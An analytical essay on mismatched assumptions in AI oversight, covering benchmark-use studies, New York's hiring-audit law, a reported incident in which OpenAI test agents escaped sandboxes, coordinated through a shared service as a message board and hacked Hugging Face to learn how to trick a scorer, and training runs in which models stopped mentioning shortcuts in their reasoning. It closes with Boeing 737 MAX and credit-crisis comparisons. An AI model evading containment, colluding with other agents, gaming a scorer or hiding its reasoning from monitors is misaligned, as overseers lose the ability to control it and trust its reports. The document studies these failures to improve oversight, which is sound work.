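People who use benchmark scores to check a model don't all want the same thing from them. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided not to. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy, and the interviewers used the same guide with everyone.

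All the groups used scores to compare models, and they took bad scores more seriously than good ones. A very poor score could end a project, but a good one did not guarantee a product launch. The groups also agreed that people still need to try a model themselves. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but of little use for judging which of two people is healthier.

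Interviewees disagreed about whether a better benchmark score is enough. In research it usually was. One academic said that the goal "is to just push the number higher", and an AI team lead said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. Product staff wanted more before a launch. One of them gets "very nervous" when colleagues propose launching a model because of a benchmark, since nobody can know how people will use it. A policy researcher said that government needs to know a model's absolute capabilities, not only its relative ones.

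If a new model scores ten points higher than last year's on a test of chemistry knowledge, an academic learns that the new training method works, but a policy researcher still doesn't know whether either model could help someone make a poison.

Hardy and colleagues found that academics trusted benchmarks most, while policy and product staff were more sceptical. This difference probably has more to do with their jobs than with their technical knowledge. Several of the product staff were engineers, but they had to think about what would happen after a launch.

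The difference could be harmless as long as each group uses its own scores for its own purposes. It would become a problem if a number good enough for a research paper ended up in a safety filing without any warning about its limits. Hardy and colleagues did not look for such cases. Three people are far too few to show what policy staff in general think, and none of the three had a job described as regulating or auditing AI.

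### What the makers of safety tests believe

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry at the time and one at a university. Their benchmarks covered topics such as bias, toxic language and mental health, so the study provides little evidence about tests for dangerous skills in biology or hacking.

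The benchmark developers wanted safety benchmarks to measure progress, allow comparisons between companies, and hold those companies accountable. But they often didn't know whether anybody was using their own. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference but still wasn't sure whether any model developer had adopted it.

They didn't rely on published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations either. The people in industry preferred red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, along with user logs and user feedback. One of them said companies publish safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign, and that it is unclear what should follow from a good or bad score. Another worried that the scores give developers "a false sense" of safety.

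If this is typical, outsiders may give a published safety score more weight than the people who write such tests do. This mismatch would be serious because outsiders usually can't see the internal evaluations that companies rely on instead. It is also easy to miss because it can arise without anyone saying anything false. The company publishes a real score, and the reader assumes it influenced the decision to release the model.

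Benchmark developers disagreed among themselves about what to do when the people labeling answers can't agree on which ones are harmful. One developer of a mental-health benchmark saw this as a problem to overcome, and held repeated training sessions and group discussions to bring his clinical experts closer to agreement. Another developer thought that safety is subjective and that a benchmark should include the whole range of opinion. Two benchmarks could therefore both be described as measuring "harm" even though one contains only the cases experts agree on and the other includes all the disputed ones. To interpret a score of "95% safe", a reader needs to know which kind of benchmark produced it.

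Benchmarks can also become less reliable once they are public, because companies may accidentally train on the questions. A high score can then mean little more than that the model has seen the answers. One of the five benchmark developers estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes and regularly updates his benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs and had no plans to. One of those four had originally intended to, but lost the incentive because he heard so little about whether anyone used his benchmark.

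Li and colleagues drew their five participants from their own networks and social media, so the study can't show how common these findings are. They relied on participants' accounts of their companies' practices, and did not watch an evaluation or interview the officials who read the results.

### What published scores leave out

The *Evaluation Cards* project has much more data, but on published results rather than beliefs. Ghosh and colleagues gathered roughly 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked what information came with each score.

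They first checked whether someone else could repeat each test. For an ordinary benchmark, they required only two settings: the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, they also required the plan and the limits of the evaluation. Of all the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one of these items. The plan and the limits were missing for every test of agents.

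For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the collection had results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing information may be in companies' own reports but not in the collection, which takes much of its data from leaderboards and volunteers. Even so, a reader who relies on such sources has to guess how the testers ran the test, and people with different backgrounds will probably guess differently.

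For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several parties had, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold on 7.2% of the pairs. In a narrower count of 181 cases where different organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, the scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 (51.9%). The narrower count is more relevant to somebody comparing two reports of the same test, but it covers a tiny part of the collection.

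Reported scores for the same model on the same test sometimes differ widely. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. For Meta's Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, one organisation reported 20.9% and another 61.8%.

But some of these may not be cases of two testers disagreeing about the same model. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models that share the name. In a check, Ghosh and colleagues' software matched the names of models correctly 98.3% of the time, but those of benchmarks only 77.4% of the time. They acknowledge that it could have mistaken different benchmarks for the same one, which would make disagreements look more common than they are. The threshold also doesn't account for ordinary variation between runs.

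The project interviewed twelve people in early 2026, including both technical and policy staff. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could reproduce a result, and most of the policy people cared about this too. Every policy participant also wanted to know who had reported the result. The policy participants had little time and wanted a clear conclusion in plain language, while technical staff wanted the settings. These needs differ but don't conflict. Someone who asks who ran a test may have exactly the same understanding of what a test is as someone who asks what temperature it used.

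### Why developers leave things out

A regulator who finds no section on bias in a company's report could conclude that the company found no bias, never checked, or checked but did not publish the results. Reuel and colleagues studied how developers report social impacts such as bias, privacy, environmental effects and the treatment of data-labeling workers. They examined 186 reports that developers published with model releases and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, and interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models.

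Reuel and colleagues scored the detail of each report from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for one that a reader could properly understand. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for the topics being scored and kept only peer-reviewed papers. A company's report could score zero for ignoring a topic such as privacy, but a paper found by searching for that topic would at least discuss it.

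Changes over time are more informative because they compare each developer's reporting with its own earlier reporting. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models, but only vaguely for the most recent release in the study. Meta already knew how to report on bias, so ignorance can't explain the change.

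The interviews suggest why companies neglect some evaluations. One person at a company said that evaluations often happen only if they support product adoption or affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". The same person described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Companies paid more attention to offensive content, which is easier to measure and can embarrass a corporate customer.

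Others gave more innocent explanations. Few good methods exist for most of these topics, and a small non-profit may have nobody available to do the work. One developer pointed out that some companies that rent out computing power won't even reveal the zip code of their data centre, which makes it hard to work out the environmental impact of using that computing power.

If the interviewees are right, developers leave much of this information unpublished because publishing it is expensive or embarrassing. They seem to understand well enough what outsiders want to know, so a mismatch explains little of their silence. Explaining the regulator's point of view to them would not change this, but a legal duty to publish might. A mismatch could still make things worse if the regulator takes the silence as good news. Nobody in the study asked regulators how they interpret it.

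### Which groups researchers have asked

None of these studies put the same questions to engineers, safety teams, evaluators, auditors and regulators. Hardy and colleagues used one interview guide for research, product and policy staff, but not for auditors or regulators. The twelve people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed came closer to covering all these groups, and three of them ran evaluations for government agencies. But the interviewers mostly asked what information people needed and whether they liked a new tool, not what they thought a result meant.

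Researchers could give people from all five groups the same one-page test report and ask what the result rules out, which would take less work than following dozens of releases. They would learn more by also comparing answers within each group, because engineers might disagree with each other as much as with regulators.

In the table below, "no data" means the studies above have no separate evidence on that group. The largest gaps are for safety teams and auditors.

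| Group | What AI or a model is | What a test score means | Why people run or report tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and AI researchers | Krafft and colleagues: two-thirds preferred definitions based on an ideal. Anthis and colleagues: divided over tool or mind | Hardy and colleagues: often enough to show progress in research, but not enough to launch a product | Reuel and colleagues: product adoption, regulation and reputation |
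| Safety teams inside developers | No data | No data | No data |
| Evaluators and makers of tests | No data | Li and colleagues: test makers doubted published safety scores. Ghosh and colleagues: evaluators wanted to be able to repeat the test | Li and colleagues: to measure progress, compare models and hold companies accountable |
| Auditors | No data | No data | No data |
| Policy staff who do not enforce rules | No data | Hardy and colleagues: a relative score is not enough. Ghosh and colleagues: it matters who reported it | No data |
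| Regulators | Legal texts only, with thresholds for training compute; no data on what officials believe | No data | No data |

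## Case reports of AI oversight that rested on a disputed or false assumption

Surveys and interviews can show that groups assume different things about AI, but it takes real cases of oversight to show whether the differences did any damage. Several are now public. New York City wrote a law on hiring software that left employers to judge whether it applied to them. OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities in an environment that its staff wrongly believed was sealed. Google accidentally trained a model in a way that made its written reasoning less informative. An important assumption was false or unsettled in each case, but conflicting views of the technology explain less of the trouble than false beliefs that everybody shared and warnings that never reached the right person.

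### A hiring law that lets employers decide whether it applies

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (2024), a field study of how employers responded, describes it as the world's first law requiring companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an independent auditor must examine a tool before an employer first uses it and every year afterward, the employer must publish a summary, and the penalty is up to $1,500 per violation.

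In a bias audit, the auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes, usually by dividing one group's selection rate by the rate for the group the tool selects most often. If a tool passes 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that deals with job discrimination, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. *Null Compliance* avoids the term "bias audit" because the test covers only this kind of bias and only these groups. An older applicant who hears that a tool has had a bias audit could easily assume that the audit checked for age bias.

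The larger problem is that the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decision-making. Under the city's final rule, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. An earlier proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). Jacob Metcalf, who worked on the field study, said the law gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether they are within its scope. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* states that employers can properly say the law does not apply as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision.

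Suppose a program ranks 1,000 applicants and a manager reads the top 50 applications before choosing someone. The employer can say that a person made the decision, since the manager chose freely among the 50. But the software alone rejected the other 950. Whether the law applies depends on whether "the decision" means the final choice or every step that eliminates an applicant, and honest people could disagree about that.

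The field study found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices about automated tools among 267 employers, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Some of the other employers may have broken the law, some may not use such tools, and some may have concluded that their managers play the main role. An outsider can't tell from a company's website which explanation applies.

The audits that employers published mostly met the EEOC's rule of thumb, although other research suggested that many hiring tools do not. The researchers therefore suspected that employers post favourable audits and withhold the rest. A bad audit could lead to a discrimination lawsuit, so a company's lawyers might reasonably advise that ignoring Local Law 144 is less risky.

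In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one instance of potential non-compliance, and that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances the department had missed.

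The disagreement over scope meets the first test for a case like this, because the city published its broader proposal before anyone could know how employers would behave. But it looks more like a loophole than a misunderstanding, because employers' lawyers seem to have understood the wording well and had a financial reason to read it narrowly.

The law's wording also doesn't fully explain why the state's auditors found so much more than the department did, since both applied the same law. They may have disagreed about borderline tools, and "potential" non-compliance might turn out to be lawful. But Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list more ordinary failings, including inconsistent intake of complaints, incomplete records and little proactive checking. The department has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, but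 even if it does, an employer could still escape the law by letting a manager make the final decision.

### Agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are virtual computers that are supposed to have no uncontrolled connection to anything outside. To measure the models' full abilities, it switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, which was sensible as long as the sandboxes contained the models.

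OpenAI's controls did not keep its agents isolated from each other or from the internet. Some tasks required extra software, so OpenAI let agents in different sandboxes reach one shared internal service that supplied it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the controls balanced security against usefulness, based on the company's understanding of the threat at the time. The agents turned the service into a message board and later used it to reach the internet. METR (2026), which investigated with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated this way. About 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

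The reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many already had the correct answers, which they had obtained by cheating. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject answers that they had not earned by the intended route. But OpenAI used its own version of the scorer, which didn't check how the agents got their answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

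Another weakness of the test was that it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Agents kept working on these tasks and tried increasingly risky methods, whereas a tester might expect an impossible task to produce a zero and do no other harm. These tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Training had probably made this behavior worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents in one training run had become more and more inclined to look for and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings.

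OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later, the service went down under the load. The security team found that agents had gained administrator access to it, closed the routes it knew about, and let the tests resume on July 7. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or recognise why it mattered, and by July 8 agents had built a new one.

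OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20.

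The people who ran the tests and the security team both wrongly believed that the sandboxes would hold. The testers relied on this belief when they switched off the safeguards, and the security team relied on it when it let the tests resume. People outside the company might not have caught the error either. One of the outside investigators wrote a Planned Obsolescence essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

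The July 5 failure was different because the leaders who handled the outage were missing a fact that they could have understood without a new way of thinking about AI. Responders at OpenAI had identified the message board eight days earlier, and a good log of earlier alerts might have been enough to inform the leaders.

The advice on June 27 is the best candidate for a real mismatch. The responders knew that agents were communicating through an unauthorised channel, and the run continued anyway. Perhaps they expected a hacking test to produce some hacking. A researcher who studies whether models respect limits might have stopped the test after seeing the same alert. But this is a guess, because OpenAI has not explained the advice. June 27 was a Saturday, and the on-call staff may simply have had few colleagues to ask.

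The messages staff wrote to each other that day would settle this. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the technical report, criticises it for including none of the employees' reasoning. The outside investigation can't fill that gap because, as Greenblatt explains, the agreement with OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all the data came from July 7 to July 13. It did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or of OpenAI's own investigation. Redwood Research also believes that the published version leaves out important information because the investigators and OpenAI could not agree on how to describe it. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings, but OpenAI's own account remains the main evidence of what its staff believed.

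The same commentary argues that OpenAI mistakenly sees the problem as mostly prosaic. People can read the incident as a security failure, which calls for better sandboxes, or as a training failure, in which case better sandboxes only delay the next attempt. The criticism seems a little unfair, because OpenAI's plan includes changes to training and closer monitoring of the agents' reasoning as well as stronger containment.

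### Reasoning that training had changed

Closer monitoring of a model's reasoning helps only if the model tends to write down what it is doing. Training can weaken that tendency without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring program rates the attempt, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. If the score includes a penalty whenever the reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and training encourages both.

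Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied such a penalty. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, features of the model's solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common, while words about cheating became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

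A safety team that counted only the shortcuts openly discussed in the model's written reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. The team would have missed 112 of every 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training and 364 of every 1,000 at the end.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring no longer took the reasoning into account, and the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. Since training alone did not produce the same fall in mentions, the penalty is more likely to have caused it. But this compares only two runs, and a larger model might respond differently.

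The engineers and the safety team presumably both believed that nothing was penalising the reasoning. If so, they shared another error, which they could have discovered by inspecting the scoring program but not by comparing their views. A mismatch could arise later, once the developer knows about the penalty and an outside evaluator does not. The evaluator might read thousands of pages of innocent-looking reasoning without seeing any sign of how training had shaped it. Evaluators therefore learn much less from a model's raw reasoning if they don't also have a history of its training.

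Anthropic made a related mistake with several of its Claude models. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring process in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning. Exposure may be less harmful than Google's penalty because the scorer may ignore the reasoning, but it may also reward reasoning that looks good.

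Redwood Research thinks a check of 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random samples contain none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected less than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

However, the person who inspects the samples has to know that exposed reasoning is a fault. Redwood Research suggests that miscommunication about this may have been part of the problem, though it admits to speculating wildly about what happened inside the company. Many teams may have built training tasks in parallel, with nobody responsible for making sure that all of them kept the reasoning hidden. That failure could happen even among people who understood one another perfectly.

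The error did not invalidate Anthropic's safety claims for these models. Redwood Research notes that the company did not rely much on readable reasoning in its risk report, and therefore gave it less priority. The same error would do far more damage at a company whose whole safety argument depended on reading what its models write.

People who agree about the general danger can still disagree about a particular model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) described readable reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, so it is about as close to a shared view as this field has come. Fourteen months later, two of its contributors, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, were arguing in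 public about how much readable reasoning was left. OpenAI had just launched Astra, a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when it tried to evade oversight. TNW (2026) reported that Pachocki wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

### Whether the law covers a model under test

The European Union's AI Act excludes research, testing and development on an AI model before a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. By OpenAI's account, the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. A developer can therefore argue that the Act did not apply, however serious the consequences.

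The exclusion arguably does not apply, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions and Hugging Face's servers are part of the real world. But the Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data. OpenAI was trying to test its agents inside a simulated environment, and they escaped. It is unclear whether their escape made this a real-world test or whether it remained a laboratory test that went wrong. The answer might also differ for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack than the prototype, if it was already on the market.

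The exclusion makes most sense on the assumption that a model can't do much harm to outsiders until someone releases it. That was reasonable to believe about most software when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. If legislators and developers both believed it, the law rests on a shared error, and a court could apply the exclusion exactly as legislators intended and still leave a serious danger unregulated.

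Different readings of this clause would be poor evidence of different mental models. A developer facing a large fine has a strong reason to read the exclusion broadly, and an official who wants jurisdiction has a reason to read it narrowly, even if they agree on every fact about what the agents did.

California's SB 53 leaves more to be settled later. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing the law, describes a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get powers to verify what the companies say. The report identifies choices California has to make at the start, such as which companies to include, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how to sort through incident reports.

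These questions are still open, and there is no recorded case yet under SB 53 in which oversight suffered because a company and an official read the same requirement differently. But one could arise. A company might write in its framework that it tests each model for cyber risks before release, and consider the duty fulfilled. An official might expect the framework to state which tasks the company used, how many attempts the model had, and whether the safeguards were on. California can easily prevent that dispute by publishing an example of a sufficient framework.

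### Misunderstandings that nobody reports

The failures above became public because Hugging Face noticed a break-in and announced it, a state comptroller decided to audit a city department, and Google and Anthropic published mistakes that outsiders would probably never have found. A company that looks hard for its own errors and discloses them will therefore supply more case studies than one that does neither, so counting case studies is a bad way to rank companies' safety.

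These cases also do not show how often a mismatch leads to harm. If an evaluator and an engineer discover in a meeting that they mean different things by "the model", they resolve it quickly and nobody writes a report. Only misunderstandings that are not resolved this way can become case studies, and most of those probably stay hidden too.

Of these mismatches, the one that came closest to being caught in time involved Claude Opus 4, an earlier Anthropic model. Training had exposed its reasoning to the scoring process, apparently because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid this. Redwood Research describes the episode as a miscommunication and credits METR and Anthropic with clearing it up. Anyone who had assumed that training left the reasoning alone could then correct that assumption, but training had already finished, so the correction did not undo training's effect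 on the reasoning. It also did not prevent the technical errors that later exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack includes a smaller but more successful example, which involved missing data rather than a difference in frames. METR and Redwood Research noted in an earlier version of their report that the transcripts OpenAI had given them were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back on August 15 and 16 and gave them a more comprehensive set, and they published their findings on August 26. If they had taken the first set for the whole record, they could have drawn confident conclusions from only part of the attack.

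## Investigations of failed oversight in aviation, spaceflight and finance

OpenAI has not published the messages its staff wrote before the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders can only guess what the staff believed. By contrast, after an air crash or a financial crisis, investigators and researchers can often get emails, test results and minutes from years earlier and compare what each group believed before anyone knew the outcome. They have found mismatched beliefs this way, but also people who understood a danger and had reasons to play it down, and groups that agreed with each other and were wrong.

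### How a small correction became a powerful one

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX was an update of a much older plane, with larger engines mounted further forward and higher up. This change made the nose tend to rise when the plane was already at a high angle of attack, meaning a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor measured a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Each plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

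At first MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and more than quadrupled its limit, to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly. Boeing had earlier built a gentler version for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

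An aircraft manufacturer has to rate how serious each possible failure would be, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would easily recognise the problem, act immediately, and need no exceptional skill or strength. Guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

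Boeing checked the rating in a simulator by moving the stabiliser and observing how pilots responded, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. A faulty sensor also triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, and it sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall. The pilots in both crashes had to make sense of all this at once. After the 2016 redesign, pilots reassessed MCAS in a simulator, and Boeing left the rating unchanged.

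Pilots were assumed to need four seconds to react, one to recognise the fault and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, an amount a pilot should be able to overcome. At the same rate, a single activation under the new limit could last more than nine seconds. The first activations on the two crashed planes lasted ten and nine seconds, according to the flight recorders.

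The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on pilot reaction times. The guidance's three-second figure dated back decades, to a time when crews constantly watched the autopilot. Research on airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even when the pilots expected the event.

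Boeing also had its own evidence from a 2012 simulator session. One of its pilots, helped by teamwork, took about four seconds to respond, while another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents from 2015 to 2018. The House committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA, and the two most senior managers of the MAX programme said they had not known about it.

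### What the FAA's reviewers knew

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but nobody there seems to have had complete information about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments. Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version. The panel believed that if FAA engineers had known all the details, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document for working through an unusual design question. None of the MAX's 88 issue papers was specifically about MCAS.

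Programme leaders at Boeing approved the more powerful MCAS at a meeting on the morning of 30 March 2016. At 11:16 that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew about the redesign. Because the manual no longer mentioned MCAS, the FAA board that assessed pilot training could not judge what pilots needed to learn about it.

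Boeing also did much of the checking itself. The FAA lets some Boeing employees, called Authorized Representatives, approve work on its behalf, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to the company. The FAA at first kept the right to approve the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it handed both approvals to Boeing in the last few months before certification.

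Boeing employees also differed in how they understood MCAS. In December 2015 an Authorized Representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble. When somebody asked a similar question six months later, an engineer wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately if its data were faulty. The chief project engineer approved the design without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. An FAA reviewer who shared the chief project engineer's understanding of MCAS would still have missed the danger.

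### Misunderstanding or concealment

The FAA's reviewers thought of MCAS as a modest addition to an older function called Speed Trim, but the engineers who redesigned it had made it much more powerful. Documents from before the crashes record this mismatch, which Boeing employees helped to create. At a meeting in 2013, staff planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. An Authorized Representative, whose job was to look after the FAA's interests, approved the plan.

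Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the House committee that its staff had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to the FAA and described it as new, and that FAA personnel had watched test flights of the expanded version. The committee's report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, accepts that the FAA received information about MCAS and that it is hard to know whether Boeing's omissions were deliberate deception or bad judgement.

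Still, commercial pressure explains the 2013 plan better than misunderstanding does. The people at that meeting understood the FAA well enough to predict how it would react to a new function, and they chose their words accordingly.

Pilot reaction time was a different kind of problem, because Boeing's assessment and the FAA's guidance both used four seconds. Comparing assumptions would not have revealed a disagreement unless someone had mentioned the pilot who took ten seconds.

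Another dispute about the MAX shows that regulators can approve a risky design even when their own specialists understand the risk. FAA specialists worried that debris from an engine breaking apart could damage the cable controlling the rudder. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, recommended against accepting the design, but their managers accepted it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing was short of staff, and that there were signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did certification work. Either problem could weaken oversight even if everyone involved understood MCAS perfectly.

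### Ratings that passed between two groups

Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit-rating agencies divided the work of rating a single product between two groups of specialists. One group rated asset-backed securities (ABSs), which are claims on the payments from a pool of loans such as mortgages. A bank divides these claims into layers called tranches, and the lowest tranche takes the first losses. The other group rated collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which were originally built from corporate debt in much the same way. Banks then began to build CDOs out of tranches of ABSs, and these combined products needed ratings too.

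MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, used 87 interviews and documents from the time to investigate how specialists evaluated asset-backed securities (ABSs) and collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The two had very similar structures, but specialists evaluated them differently for historical reasons. Government-sponsored bodies had long guaranteed investors against defaults on many American mortgages, so mortgage specialists worried mainly that borrowers would repay early when interest rates fell. CDO specialists worried about default, and especially about whether many borrowers would default together, which they called credit correlation. Evaluations of ABSs did not include this idea, at least not explicitly.

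At all three main agencies, the CDO group accepted the ABS group's ratings of the combined product's parts, then analysed the whole largely as it would an ordinary CDO. Neither group treated the combination as a new kind of product that needed its own method.

An invented example shows why the ratings of the individual securities were not enough. Suppose a CDO contains ten securities, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its safest tranche loses money only if at least four of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 1,000. If all ten depend so heavily on house prices that they fail together, the chance is 1 in 20. Each security could have the same rating in both cases, so the CDO group couldn't tell from the ratings which case it faced.

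In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated total losses from the financial crisis at $1.4 trillion, including $290 billion on collateralized debt obligations made from asset-backed securities, the largest category.

This is stronger evidence for the harm of mismatch than the MAX case, because MacKenzie describes how the two methods differed and how a rating moved from one group to the other. But other people in the market understood the difference and made money from it. A bank could buy fairly risky assets that paid high interest, package them so that the agencies rated most of the package highly, and keep most of the difference in interest. One participant called this "the game" when speaking to MacKenzie in June 2006, a year before the crisis began. If the rating groups had noticed the problem and changed their methods, they would have threatened a very profitable business.

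MacKenzie deliberately concentrates on methods and organisation rather than the agencies' desire for fees, and he warns that the weight of each is very difficult to measure. Only 29 of his interviews took place before the crisis, and those were about corporate CDOs, so most of what people told him about the combined product came after it had failed. The agencies' own technical reports help fill this gap.

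Many investors made the damage worse by relying on ratings instead of doing their own analysis. In one survey that MacKenzie cites, 74% of US fund managers were not allowed to buy anything rated below a set minimum. CDOs also replaced the cautious investors who had previously examined and bought the riskier tranches of mortgage securities, so the market lost a check just as the products became harder to understand.

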